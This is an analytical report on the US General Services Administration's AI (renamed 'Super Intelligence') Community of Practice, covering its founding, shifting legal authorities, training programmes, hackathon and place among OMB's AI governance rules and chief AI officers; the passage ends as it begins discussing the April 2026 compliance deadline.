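# The GSA AI Community of Practice and the carrying out of federal AI policy

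## The community, its host agency and its mandate

The AI Community of Practice is a forum where US government staff learn about artificial intelligence and share their experience of using it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and provides shared services and technology for the rest of the federal government, has run it since autumn 2019. Members receive a newsletter, attend talks and training, and can join working groups. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Super Intelligence (SI) Community of Practice, because President Trump changed the government's word for AI.

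Federal AI policy comes from outside the community. Most of the detail comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda tell agencies how to carry out policy. The policy's three main instruments are public inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI, chief AI officers who answer for those uses, and rules for managing the risks. How much credit the community can claim for what agencies do with AI depends first on its authority, which is less than some of GSA's own descriptions suggest.

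### Statutes, orders and memoranda

A statute binds agencies until Congress amends it or it expires. An executive order is a directive from the president to executive branch officials. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that an order must rest on legal authority, which the president cites in the text. A later president can revoke the order at will. An OMB memorandum gives agencies instructions for carrying out statutes and orders, with deadlines and templates. Agencies must follow the memorandum, but OMB can replace it.

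*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how federal AI policy changed with the new administration. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 had placed more than 100 requirements on agencies. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 and told OMB to revise its two 2024 memoranda on AI. In April, OMB issued the replacements, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

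The underlying statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020, did not change. The Act, which appears in the notes to Title 40 of the U.S. Code, requires OMB to send every agency head a memorandum on AI and to update it every two years for ten years. A president can therefore have the memorandum rewritten, but OMB must still issue one. According to GAO, the next update is due by April 2027.

### The launch in 2019

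Anil Cheriyan, director of GSA's Technology Transformation Services (TTS), described the plan for the community at a White House summit on AI in September 2019. TTS helps other agencies modernise their technology. According to GovLoop's *GSA to Launch AI Community of Practice & Center of Excellence*, TTS would first connect the people across government who were already using AI or wanted to. Their knowledge would then inform a larger programme called Centers of Excellence, in which technical experts work inside an agency alongside its staff. Some community members might also work at an agency temporarily. Cheriyan hoped to launch by early October.

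The kickoff came a few weeks late, at the end of October or the start of November. Steven Babitch, who led the community, announced it the following week in *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice*. Attendees discussed chatbots, AI in grant making, and a framework for deciding whether a problem was suited to AI. The executive sponsors were Cheriyan and Suzette Kent, the Federal Chief Information Officer, who oversaw government technology policy from OMB.

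Babitch gave the community the job of helping members share best practices, use cases and lessons learned, and of circulating tools, playbooks and success stories. Its scope was wide and, sensibly for 2019, included rule-based automation and robotic process automation (software that repeats routine clerical steps) as well as machine learning. ExecutiveGov's *GSA's AI Community of Practice Outlines Workforce Partnership Priorities* reports that he also planned workshops, quarterly sessions and a repository of AI use cases.

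President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 in February 2019 to start the American AI Initiative. Babitch cited the order as the policy the community would serve, but did not point to any clause directing GSA to set up a forum.

### 2019 or 2020?

GSA has since changed the founding date it gives for the community. The current version of its page *About the community*, last updated on 4 November 2026, gives 2020. Its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2023* gives the same year and states that the community was formed after the AI in Government Act of 2020.

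The annual report cannot be right that the community was founded in 2020 after the act. The act became law on 27 December 2020, about fourteen months after the community's kickoff and only four days before the end of the year. A December 2020 copy of GSA's web page *Artificial Intelligence Community* shows that the community already had 959 members and that GSA still linked it to the 2019 order. The annual report also gives the act the wrong public law number (116-283, where the U.S. Code has 116-260), so it is an unreliable source for legal history.

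The date "2020" probably refers to the government's fiscal year 2020, which began on 1 October 2019 and so included the kickoff. GSA's annual report dates the community's early role to "FY20", and someone may later have dropped the "fiscal". Either way, 2019 is the date to use, because the launch notice is the document closest to the event.

### The AI Center of Excellence is a different body

In December 2020, Congress created the AI Center of Excellence, a programme inside GSA. The *AI in Government Act of 2020*, which does not mention a community of practice, gives the Center seven duties and requires GSA's administrator to staff it. The Center was to regularly convene people from agencies, industry, federal laboratories and universities, and to publish information about agencies' AI programmes and pilots. It was to advise GSA, OMB and agencies on buying and using AI, help agencies apply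 federal data policy, and consult with the agencies that fund AI projects or set standards. It was also to advise OMB on policy for agencies' use of AI, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on research and investment.

The act gave the Center, not the community, the duty to convene and the job of advising OMB on policy. The two bodies are easily confused because the community mostly convenes staff and passes on news of pilots, work that GSA describes in nearly the words of the statute in the 2023 annual report. The report also names the TTS Centers of Excellence as the community's sponsor. Most likely, GSA used the community to meet the Center's duty to convene, and then came to describe the community as created by the act.

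GAO's account is also inconsistent, because it dates the Center to "the fall of 2019" but attributes it to an act that Congress passed a year later. Since TTS was planning both a community and an AI centre in September 2019, the Center may well have started as an administrative project that Congress later wrote into law.

The same September 2025 GAO report lists ten executive branch groups that help oversee or advise on federal AI. The Center is on the list, but the community is not. Most of the others are science policy bodies in or around the White House, such as the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the National AI Advisory Committee. GAO found the groups by reviewing laws and executive orders, a method that would miss a forum an agency started with a blog post, however active it was. The list also omits the Chief AI Officers Council, which OMB chairs. The community's absence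 is good evidence that it lacks a formal role in oversight, but it does little to show whether anyone finds the community useful.

Congress set the section creating the Center to lapse after five years, on 27 December 2025, and the text in the U.S. Code shows no extension. Unless Congress has renewed the section elsewhere, GSA has had no duty under it to convene agencies on AI since then. A separate act of December 2020 keeps the wider Centers of Excellence programme going until December 2027, and under that act GSA can help agencies with AI if they ask and reimburse the cost. The community, which never had its own statute, still meets.

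### What the community cannot do

GSA calls the community "instrumental in guiding the practical implementation of responsible SI within the federal government", and then lists a newsletter, events and working groups as its means. The community can use these to inform people, train them and connect them with each other. It cannot issue a rule, approve or block an AI system, or penalise an agency for misusing one.

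Those powers belong to OMB, which writes the government-wide rules, and to the agencies, which decide on their own systems. At GSA, for example, the *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* has internal governance bodies evaluate proposed uses of AI for feasibility, risk and legal compliance, and then approve or reject them. Some members of the community's steering committee are chief AI officers, but their authority comes from their own agencies. An agency can ignore the community's advice without breaking any rule, even if its staff attend every meeting.

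### A new home and a new name

The community began in the Solutions division of TTS and still had a TTS sponsor in fiscal year 2023. By 1 June 2026, it belonged to the Office of Governmentwide Policy and the Office of Technology Policy, according to an earlier version of GSA's *About the community* from that date. On paper, it moved from a unit that does technology projects with agencies to one concerned with policy across government.

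GSA's pages don't give a reason or a date for the move, which happened between the 2023 annual report and June 2026. GSA's 2025 staff cuts may have led to the move, but only the timing suggests this. In September 2025 GAO still placed the AI Center of Excellence in TTS, so by mid-2026 the community may have been in a different part of GSA from the Center it once served.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The law firm Wiley explains the order in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The new term covers what federal law already defined as AI: a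 machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. GSA switched sooner, and its main page for the community, *SI Community of Practice*, had the new name by 23 October.

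Very little else changed. Apart from the new term, the June and November versions of the "about" page have the same mission, goals, host offices and list of authorities. The substitution was incomplete, as the page still offers members sessions on "AI ethics". The new name does not mean that the community now works on machines more intelligent than people.

### The authorities GSA cites

The list of legal authorities has changed far more over the years than the work has.

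| Date | Authorities GSA cited | Place in GSA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Executive Order 13859 | TTS, Solutions division |
| Fiscal year 2023 | AI in Government Act; Executive Order 13960; AI Training Act | TTS Centers of Excellence, as sponsor |
| June and November 2026 | AI Training Act; M-25-21; M-25-22; 2025 orders on removing barriers to AI leadership and on AI education for young people | Office of Governmentwide Policy and Office of Technology Policy |

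The AI Training Act, a 2022 law on teaching federal staff about AI, is the only item in both of the later lists. It also most closely fits what the community does, though Congress assigned the act's duties to the director of OMB, working with GSA's administrator. The two 2025 memoranda and the order on removing barriers are the current administration's general AI policy. The order on education, according to its title, concerns "American Youth", which makes it an odd basis for a forum of civil servants.

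The most interesting omission from the web page's list is Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020 to set common principles for trustworthy AI in government. The inventories trace back to this order. GAO counted it among the sources of current requirements in 2025, and it remains in force. Under M-25-21, OMB must still use the Chief AI Officers Council to advance the order's principles. The omission has no legal effect. The AI in Government Act is also gone from the list, but its removal is consistent with the lapse of the section on the Center.

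These lists mostly show which policies GSA wanted the community to be seen serving at the time. An agency does not need a specific statute to run a mailing list and a monthly meeting, and citing M-25-21 does not give the community any of the powers that OMB and agencies hold under it.

In 2019, only federal employees with a .gov or .mil email address could join the community. GSA now admits all government employees, contractors who support an agency's mission, and people working in academia, provided they have a .gov, .mil or .edu address or one from a state, local or tribal government.

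## Training, events and shared tools

Training reaches more people than anything else the community does and has the clearest basis in law. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (U.S. Congress, 2022), usually called the AI Training Act, required OMB, working with GSA, to provide AI training by October 2023 and at least once a year after that until the requirement lapses in October 2032.

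The act is aimed at people who buy and manage technology. It covers staff responsible for programme management, contracting, logistics, cost estimating, and the development and testing of systems, and agency heads can add others. The Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration are exempt. The training must explain how AI works, what it can do for government, what risks it poses (Congress named discrimination and privacy), how to reduce them, and where the technology is heading. OMB must also have a way to measure participation and collect feedback. The act doesn't require staff to attend or OMB to test what they learned.

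### The Stanford series of 2023

The community supplied the first programme less than three weeks before the deadline. It ran six one-hour online sessions with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI between 18 and 28 September 2023. The federal Chief Information Officers Council advertised the sessions in *AI Training* to all federal employees, a much larger group than the act covers.

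The sessions followed the statutory topics closely. Peter Norvig taught the fundamentals and Rishi Bommasani foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Other sessions covered safety (Anthony Corso), bias and privacy (Jen King), the public sector's uses of AI (Daniel Ho), and the future of robotics (Fei-Fei Li). King also sat on the community's steering committee, a group of government and academic experts that advises on its programme.

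GSA counted 4,842 federal employees who attended at least one session, a large audience for a voluntary lunchtime webinar and roughly two and a half times the community's membership at the start of that month. About a third held leadership roles. Total attendance was 13,598, or nearly three sessions per person, and 83% of attendees were satisfied.

### The 2024 series, and whether there was one in 2025

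The 2024 series was longer, with 21 sessions in three tracks between 4 September and 29 October. George Washington University Law School taught the acquisition track, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy taught leadership and policy, and Stanford taught the technical track. The acquisition track came closest to what Congress had asked for. It was not mandatory, but one attendee thought it "should become mandatory training for all Contracting Officers".

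More than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered in 2024, and the average satisfaction rating was 92%, according to GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024). The registration total is about three times the 2023 figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2023 figure counts people who attended. An earlier GSA post, also titled *Empowering responsible AI* (2024), put registrations at over 12,000, 41% more than in the previous year. That implies about 8,500 registrations in 2023, so somewhat under 60% of those who registered that year came to a session. At the same rate, about 8,000 people would have attended in 2024.

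Public sources show no sign of a live series in 2025. In September of that year, *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) described the series in the present tense, with the same three tracks, but gave no 2025 dates or attendance. GSA's undated *Community of Practice* page lists only the 2023 and 2024 sessions, although GSA updated it after turning the 2024 recordings into e-learning modules, which it had planned to do in early 2025. GSA most likely offered the recordings that year but no new sessions.

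OMB still had a legal duty to provide the training programme, which GAO listed among OMB's current requirements in July 2025. Recordings may satisfy this duty, since the act lets OMB "otherwise provide" a programme, but OMB must also update the content at least every two years. In June 2025 Representative Nancy Mace introduced a bill to give GSA the lead on the programme and extend it to more staff. congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* shows no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced.

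### Membership

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | 959 |
| Start of fiscal year 2023 (October 2022) | 1,219 |
| End of fiscal year 2023 (September 2023) | 2,895 |
| Undated, probably 2025 | Over 12,000 |

Most of the community's 137% membership growth in fiscal year 2023 may reflect sign-ups for one course, although GSA presented the growth as a sign of the community's value to its members. Of the 1,676 people who joined that year, 1,035 joined in September, the month of the Stanford series, and GSA attributed the surge to the series. Interest was rising anyway, since the community gained an average of 58 members a month in the other eleven months, compared with about a dozen a month in the previous two years.

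The later jump to 12,000 is harder to interpret because GSA may have changed its membership rules. By October 2026, anyone who registered for an event automatically became a member, according to GSA's *Events and training*. This can't have been the practice in 2023, when at least 1,900 Stanford series attendees were not members at the end of the month. If GSA had adopted the rule by autumn 2024, that year's 14,000 registrations could account for most of the increase. Either way, members are people on a mailing list, and it is not known how many of the 12,000 attend the monthly meeting.

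### What these numbers can show

These figures don't measure whether anyone worked differently afterwards. A contracting officer can register for a session on buying AI, watch it, rate it highly, and keep using the old contract language. People who volunteer for a course are also likely to be keener on AI than their colleagues, so even if they later wrote better contracts, the course might not be the reason.

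Measuring the training's effect would require, for example, comparing contracts or risk assessments from before and after it, or from offices with high and low attendance. The 2023 annual report includes no such comparison. In its "Outcomes" column, GSA listed "Increased AI literacy and awareness in the federal government" beside the membership total, but gave no measure of literacy. Congress had asked only for participation and feedback, though, and GSA collected both.

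### Working groups and the governance toolkit

Members from different agencies also produce resources for each other. In fiscal year 2023 the community had three working groups, on responsible AI, natural language processing (software that handles human language) and computer vision. Their leaders came from seven agencies, including the departments of Veterans Affairs, Energy and Defense.

GSA later rearranged the working groups. The newer ones run the community, with jobs such as planning events and outreach, while "practice areas" cover technical subjects, including generative AI and AI security. GSA's list of practice areas does not include responsible AI, though the list may be incomplete.

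The best-documented product is GSA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Toolkit* (2022), which is mostly about privacy despite its title. It credits six people from GSA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Agriculture. The annual report wrongly lists it as a 2023 publication.

The toolkit has two parts. The first is a map of the officials who should take part in an AI project, such as the privacy officer, lawyers, data scientists and users, arranged around the government's standard privacy principles. The second is a set of questions for each stage of a project, with the people to involve and the documents to consult:

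- When choosing the problem, the team asks what purpose the algorithm serves and whether the agency has authority to collect the data.
- When gathering data, it asks who owns the data, how to protect it, and whether it represents the people concerned.
- When building and testing, it sets an accuracy threshold, weighing false positives against false negatives, and asks whether less personal data would work as well.
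- At deployment, it asks how people will know that an algorithm is being applied to them, and whether they can see and correct their data.

These are good questions, and a team that had never run an AI project would save time by starting from them. But the toolkit doesn't explain what counts as a good enough answer, and it states that it is not "guidance or a checklist". Its contents page also lists a stage for updating algorithms that has no page of questions, although the testing pages touch on changes to a model. GSA's annual report doesn't say how many agencies used the toolkit.

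### The Applied AI Challenges

In 2023 the community hosted two competitions in which companies and other outside groups showed AI products to government staff. The healthcare challenge, which ended with an event on 2 May, drew 53 submissions. The large language model challenge, on 31 August, drew 88. Each had four winners. The winners included a Duke University system for predicting behavioural emergencies in hospital and a tool from the company SoKat for managing solicitations, which are documents inviting bids for agency contracts.

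The first event had 145 government attendees and the second 168, counting approved contractors. The events gave agencies a quick look at the market and vendors access to possible customers. GSA reported the average number of minutes attendees stayed but did not report any purchases that followed.

### The symposium and the agents course of 2026

On 3 June 2026 the community and the training arm of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service held a four-hour online symposium on generative AI. The programme covered writing prompts, choosing models, security, privacy, responsible deployment and buying AI.

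A more demanding course followed in July. GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems* describes nine weekly sessions on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. Participants needed a basic knowledge of software engineering. They read chapters and took a quiz before each session, and the instructor used the results to correct misunderstandings. These quizzes came closer to measuring learning than anything in the earlier series. To earn credit, though, participants had to answer three short quizzes during each session, and their answers did not have to be correct.

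### The autumn 2026 hackathon

The community's largest recent project is a competition to connect AI systems to government data and services. GSA's *Model Context Protocol Server and AI Agent Government Hackathon* sets out the rules. Government staff at any level, alone or in teams, had from 19 October to 23 November to build a prototype. GSA recommended teams of no more than five and estimated that the work would take 40 hours.

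The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An agency writes a small program, called an MCP server, that connects the AI application to the agency's data. The server gives the AI model a set of tools, each with a name and a description. When a user asks a question, the model picks a tool and sends the required inputs. The server fetches the data from the agency's system and returns it, so the model can answer from the official source instead of its training data.

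Teams chose one of three kinds of prototype. The first lets an AI application query an open dataset, such as the database of National Institutes of Health grants that GSA used in its demonstration. The second retrieves information, such as a Medicare enrollee's records, from a government service. The third submits information, such as a Veterans Affairs disability claim, to a service. Errors matter most in the third kind, because the AI system would be acting on a person's behalf.

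GSA therefore kept everything in sandboxes, test environments cut off from live services. Teams could use only public data, and nothing they built would go into public use. An entry modelled on the Medicare demonstration would presumably need invented records.

GSA told the judges to assess technical quality, innovation, support for the agency's mission, and presentation. Technical quality meant readable code, reliable performance and good MCP design, such as tool descriptions precise enough for a model to choose the right tool. Teams had to submit their own tests and results, and GSA expected them to spend half their time on evaluation and improvement. The test documentation had to discuss security, but privacy and fairness were not separate criteria. Winners get recognition from senior officials but no money.

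Vendors did much of the teaching. GSA named Databricks, OpenAI and IBM as partners. IBM and Databricks each ran two training sessions and weekly office hours. The software company Prefect also held office hours, and Harness taught a session on governing MCP servers. After the deadline, Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, held a session on moving from pilot to production. Agencies got expert help, but the companies got weeks of contact with developers who may later advise on what to buy.

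The idea probably came from a pilot by the U.S. Digital Corps, a GSA fellowship for technologists that shares a contact address with the hackathon. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) reported in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* that MCP servers improved the accuracy of data retrieval by 95%. The hackathon has no results yet, and GSA has scheduled its closing ceremony for 16 December 2026.

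### From responsible use to building

The published programme has moved towards building AI systems. In 2023, two of the six Stanford sessions were about risk, and the others explained the technology and its uses to a general audience. In 2024, GSA promoted the whole series under the title "Empowering responsible AI". By 2026, GSA was teaching engineers to design agents and asking teams for working code.

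The change partly reflects a change in the audience. An introduction to foundation models made sense in 2023, but by 2026 many staff were already using them at work. The symposium still covered responsible deployment, and the agents course covered safety. GSA's notice that the course has no ethics content concerns the credits that accountants need to keep their licences, so it is weak evidence that the course neglected risk. GSA also keeps the details of past events behind a sign-in, so the monthly meetings may have covered risk more than the public pages suggest. Still, responsible use went from being the theme of the programme in 2024 to being one topic among several by 2026.

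### USAi and OneGov

GSA also has two more direct ways to get agencies to use AI. One is USAi, a shared platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. Staff can use a chatbot, and an agency's programmers can connect the models to their own software. Agencies can also compare models on standard tests before committing to one. The other is OneGov, a purchasing strategy that GSA launched in April 2025. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates terms with a vendor once for the whole government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that GSA announced OneGov agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025.

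An employee who attends a webinar still needs a tool, a contract and a security approval before using AI at work. USAi and OneGov supply the first two, and GSA has a separate programme to speed up the third. Because GSA was training staff, negotiating contracts and running a chatbot for them, the community's own contribution is hard to isolate after mid-2025. The June symposium, for example, included a session on OneGov. USAi records how much agencies use it and what that costs, which is better evidence of adoption than a registration count but doesn't show whether they use it well.

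### The lessons agencies did not collect

The community's original purpose was to pass on lessons, but GAO reported in April 2026 that Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies didn't require it. GAO examined 13 AI purchases across the four agencies and analysed 44 contracts and agreements.

In January 2023, for example, Veterans Affairs retired a SoKat system for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses, because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the cost. Officials didn't record any lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Seven months later SoKat, apparently the same company, was among the winners of the community's challenge with a different product.

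Under M-25-22, agencies should share what they learn about buying AI through an online repository that GSA develops. OMB assigned the repository to GSA as a whole, not to the community, and GAO addressed its recommendation to GSA's administrator, who was to have the chief acquisition officer change the agency's policies. GAO describes the community separately, as a forum that meets monthly on subjects such as federal guidance on buying AI and available commercial products.

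Officials from all the agencies GAO selected, including GSA, which hosts the community, said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. This counts against any strong claim for the community, because if it had been a dependable source of purchasing lessons, officials at GSA, at least, would probably have mentioned it. The evidence is limited, since GAO's sample is small and not representative, some of the contracts are older than the community, and members may have swapped advice that nobody wrote down.

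GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect lessons and submit them to the repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. GAO's web page for the report lists all four recommendations as open but does not date that status.

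## Chief AI officers, their council and the risk rules

Named officials are responsible for each agency's AI. The first step towards this was Executive Order 13960, which in December 2020 required each agency to name a "responsible official" to coordinate work on nine principles, including that AI be lawful, accurate and understandable. The order set no rank for this official and listed no tests that an AI system had to pass. It also did not cover independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which OMB's later memoranda do cover.

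The AI in Government Act gave OMB 270 days, until September 2021, to issue a memorandum on AI. In December 2023 GAO found that OMB still hadn't done so. By then President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which required OMB to have agencies appoint chief AI officers. OMB issued its detailed rules in memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, two and a half years late.

### M-24-10 and its two risk categories

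M-24-10 gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who would coordinate the agency's use of AI, promote innovation and manage risks, stopping uses of AI where necessary. The 24 large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act also had 60 days to convene a governance board of senior officials, chaired by the deputy secretary. Every agency had 180 days to publish a compliance plan or declare that it didn't use AI.

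The risk rules applied to two categories of AI, and a system could belong to both. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect people's lives or health, critical infrastructure or the environment. Rights-impacting AI was a principal basis for decisions, such as those about benefits or jobs, that had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

Before using AI in either category, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, and have it evaluated by someone who hadn't worked on it. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, train its operators, keep humans able to intervene, and publish a plain-language notice. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to check for discrimination, consult the groups affected, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review. Where practicable, it also had to let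 people opt out and deal with a human instead.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, though OMB could grant an extension. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede a critical operation. Agencies had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

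*Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that about half of the agencies failed to produce a plan by the first deadline. The published plans disclosed little about which AI systems agencies used or how those systems might affect people.

### What M-25-21 kept and changed

M-24-10 stayed in force after President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, a rescission GAO attributes to Executive Order 14148. The memorandum was also based on the AI in Government Act, and OMB did not replace it until 3 April 2025.

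The replacement was M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. In it, OMB's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks", but he kept most of the 2024 system, including the chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and waivers.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Within 60 days | Within 60 days; agencies could keep the existing one |
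| Governance board (large agencies) | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Compliance plan | Within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | Same |
| AI under the risk rules | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, and critical infrastructure. This applies even if a human checks the output. Vought listed 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding eligibility for benefits, and hiring or firing federal staff.

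Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis", which come from the 2024 rules. A tool that finds documents for a caseworker may influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. An official who decides that a use in one of the 15 categories is not high-impact must give written notice to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision.

There are now seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route to human review or appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The impact assessment must cover costs, data quality, and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the official accepting the risk must sign. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model must test it another way, for example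 by sending it queries and examining the answers.

Vought dropped the separate duties to tell people when AI had contributed to an adverse decision and to let them opt out. He also dropped the specific requirements on equity, although impact assessments must still address unlawful discrimination. He exempted small, short pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. He told agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risks, but only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

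The new deadline may have mattered as much as any of these changes. Agencies were supposed to have safeguards in place by December 2024, and M-25-21 gave them another 16 months.

### The Chief AI Officers Council

OMB convened the Chief AI Officers Council in 2024 under Executive Order 14110, so the order's rescission left the council's position uncertain. M-25-21 required OMB to convene a council within 90 days, by 2 July 2025. Three weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended making the council the "primary venue for interagency coordination and collaboration on AI adoption". At the time, MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, found no current information on the council's status, functions or members, and OMB did not answer its questions. The council may have been meeting unannounced.

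According to *About CAIOC* on the CAIO Council's public website, the Federal Chief Information Officer chairs the council, and its members include agencies' chief AI officers and representatives of the White House science office and the Director of National Intelligence. The council coordinates agencies' use of AI, helps them comply with OMB's memoranda, and promotes shared templates and examples of good use. National security systems are outside its scope. It will lapse in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

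The CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* page calls the chair the Federal Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, but lists the current chair, Gregory Barbaccia, as Federal Chief Information Officer. The page lists 21 departments and agencies but omits the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration, even though M-25-21 makes the chief AI officers of all the large agencies members.

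Some of the seats may also be empty. GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026, could not identify a current chief AI officer at Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice or Social Security. Several other agencies had acting officers. Agencies must tell OMB about a vacancy within 30 days but do not have to announce it, so OMB may know of appointments that GovCIO couldn't confirm. The Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission now use the title "chief SI officer", following the September order on the term "super intelligence".

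In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. According to GovCIO, the task force's members will report directly to the president and his chief of staff. The task force covers national AI strategy, while the council handles agencies' own use of AI, so the two could coexist, but in a disagreement the task force would have the advantage of much better access to the president.

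### Officials who decide and staff who learn

The council's members hold formal authority over AI in their agencies. A chief AI officer who is persuaded at a council meeting that a safeguard is necessary can require it, while most members of the community would have to persuade someone else. Neither the council nor the community approves individual systems, but council members maintain the inventories, oversee compliance and decide on waivers.

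The council and the community both share examples and resources. M-25-21 tasks the council with promoting templates and exemplary uses, and the community has shared similar material since 2019. The memorandum mentions the community only in a footnote, as one of several channels through which agencies can share AI code and models.

The community's steering committee, an advisory body formed in 2022, now provides a closer connection. GSA's annual report for fiscal year 2023 lists six federal employees and two academics, David Danks and Jen King, as members. None came from OMB.

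By June 2026 the committee had seven members, all federal, and was responsible for managing the community. GSA's list includes Kathy Kim of OMB's Office of the Chief Information Officer, GSA's chief AI officer Zach Whitman, and David Gaston, chief AI officer of the National Labor Relations Board. GSA identifies Christopher Alvares (spelled "Alvarez") only as the Agriculture Department's chief data officer, but GovCIO reports that he is also its chief AI officer. Another member, Michael Hauck, is reportedly the National Science Foundation's acting chief AI officer. Gio Altamirano Rayo of the State Department is the only person on both the 2023 and 2026 lists.

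The new membership suggests that the community has moved closer to the people who make and apply AI policy. Kim could tell the committee about OMB's plans and take members' complaints back to OMB, and Whitman and Alvares could do the same with the council. The lists do not show that any of this happens, or that the committee speaks for OMB. Part of the change occurred simply because few agencies had a chief AI officer before 2024. The committee also lost its only members from outside government, the academics.

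Neither M-25-21 nor the web pages of the community and the council describe a reporting line between the two bodies. The connection is loose enough that Gaston helps to run the community even though his agency is not on the council's membership list.

### How GSA reviews a proposed use

GSA runs the community and must also follow OMB's rules itself, so its internal process shows where the community fits. GSA described the original procedure in its September 2024 compliance plan:

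1. The chief AI officer assigned each proposed use to a "steward" from the AI Safety Team, a group drawn from offices across the agency.
2. The steward summarised the proposal in their own words and presented it to the team.
3. The team assessed feasibility, benefits, privacy, security, bias and legal compliance, and approved or rejected the proposal.
4. If the use was rights-impacting or safety-impacting, the team sent a recommendation to the AI Governance Board, which made the final decision.

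Having the steward restate the proposal is a sensible precaution, because someone other than the sponsor has to understand it before the team votes.

The structure has survived the change of administration under new names. The 2025 plan merged AI into the work of the EDGE Board, GSA's data governance board. The current version calls the Safety Team the AI Oversight Committee. By October 2026, GSA's *SI governance* called the two bodies the SI Governance Board and the SI Oversight Committee.

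Under GSA's 2025 plan, a high-impact use needs an impact statement, a test plan and an independent evaluation before launch. The system's owner must monitor it after launch, and the board can order a shutdown if the system doesn't comply with the rules. GSA assigns the evaluation to the chief AI officer or a delegate. This is a weak point because the same office also promotes AI and can waive the rules. GSA had issued no waivers when it published the plan.

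GSA's plan also kept some safeguards that OMB had dropped. For "higher-impact" AI, it still requires notice to people who suffer a negative outcome, checks for discrimination, and an opt-out where practicable. These closely match the 2024 requirements for rights-impacting AI. GSA may have kept them deliberately, or it may have reused the old text, since other parts of the plan still refer to "rights-impacting" AI.

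The community has no part in these decisions. Whitman (2025), in *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, credits it with agency-wide learning sessions, meet-ups and office hours that spread good practice within GSA. The compliance plan adds the government-wide training series and a shared knowledge repository. Both documents mention the community under training and collaboration, but not in their accounts of how GSA tests a system, accepts its risks or shuts it down. A reviewer may well have learned something useful at a session, but GSA doesn't claim that this changed any particular decision.

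Few other agencies mention the community. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 compliance plans in autumn 2025 and identified one agency, Veterans Affairs, that planned to take part in the community. At least seven of the plans mentioned GSA or its USAi and OneGov programmes.

### The April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 required agencies to document their safeguards for high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 and to stop using any system that did not comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the best public account of what happened. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and checked their answers against their updated inventories.

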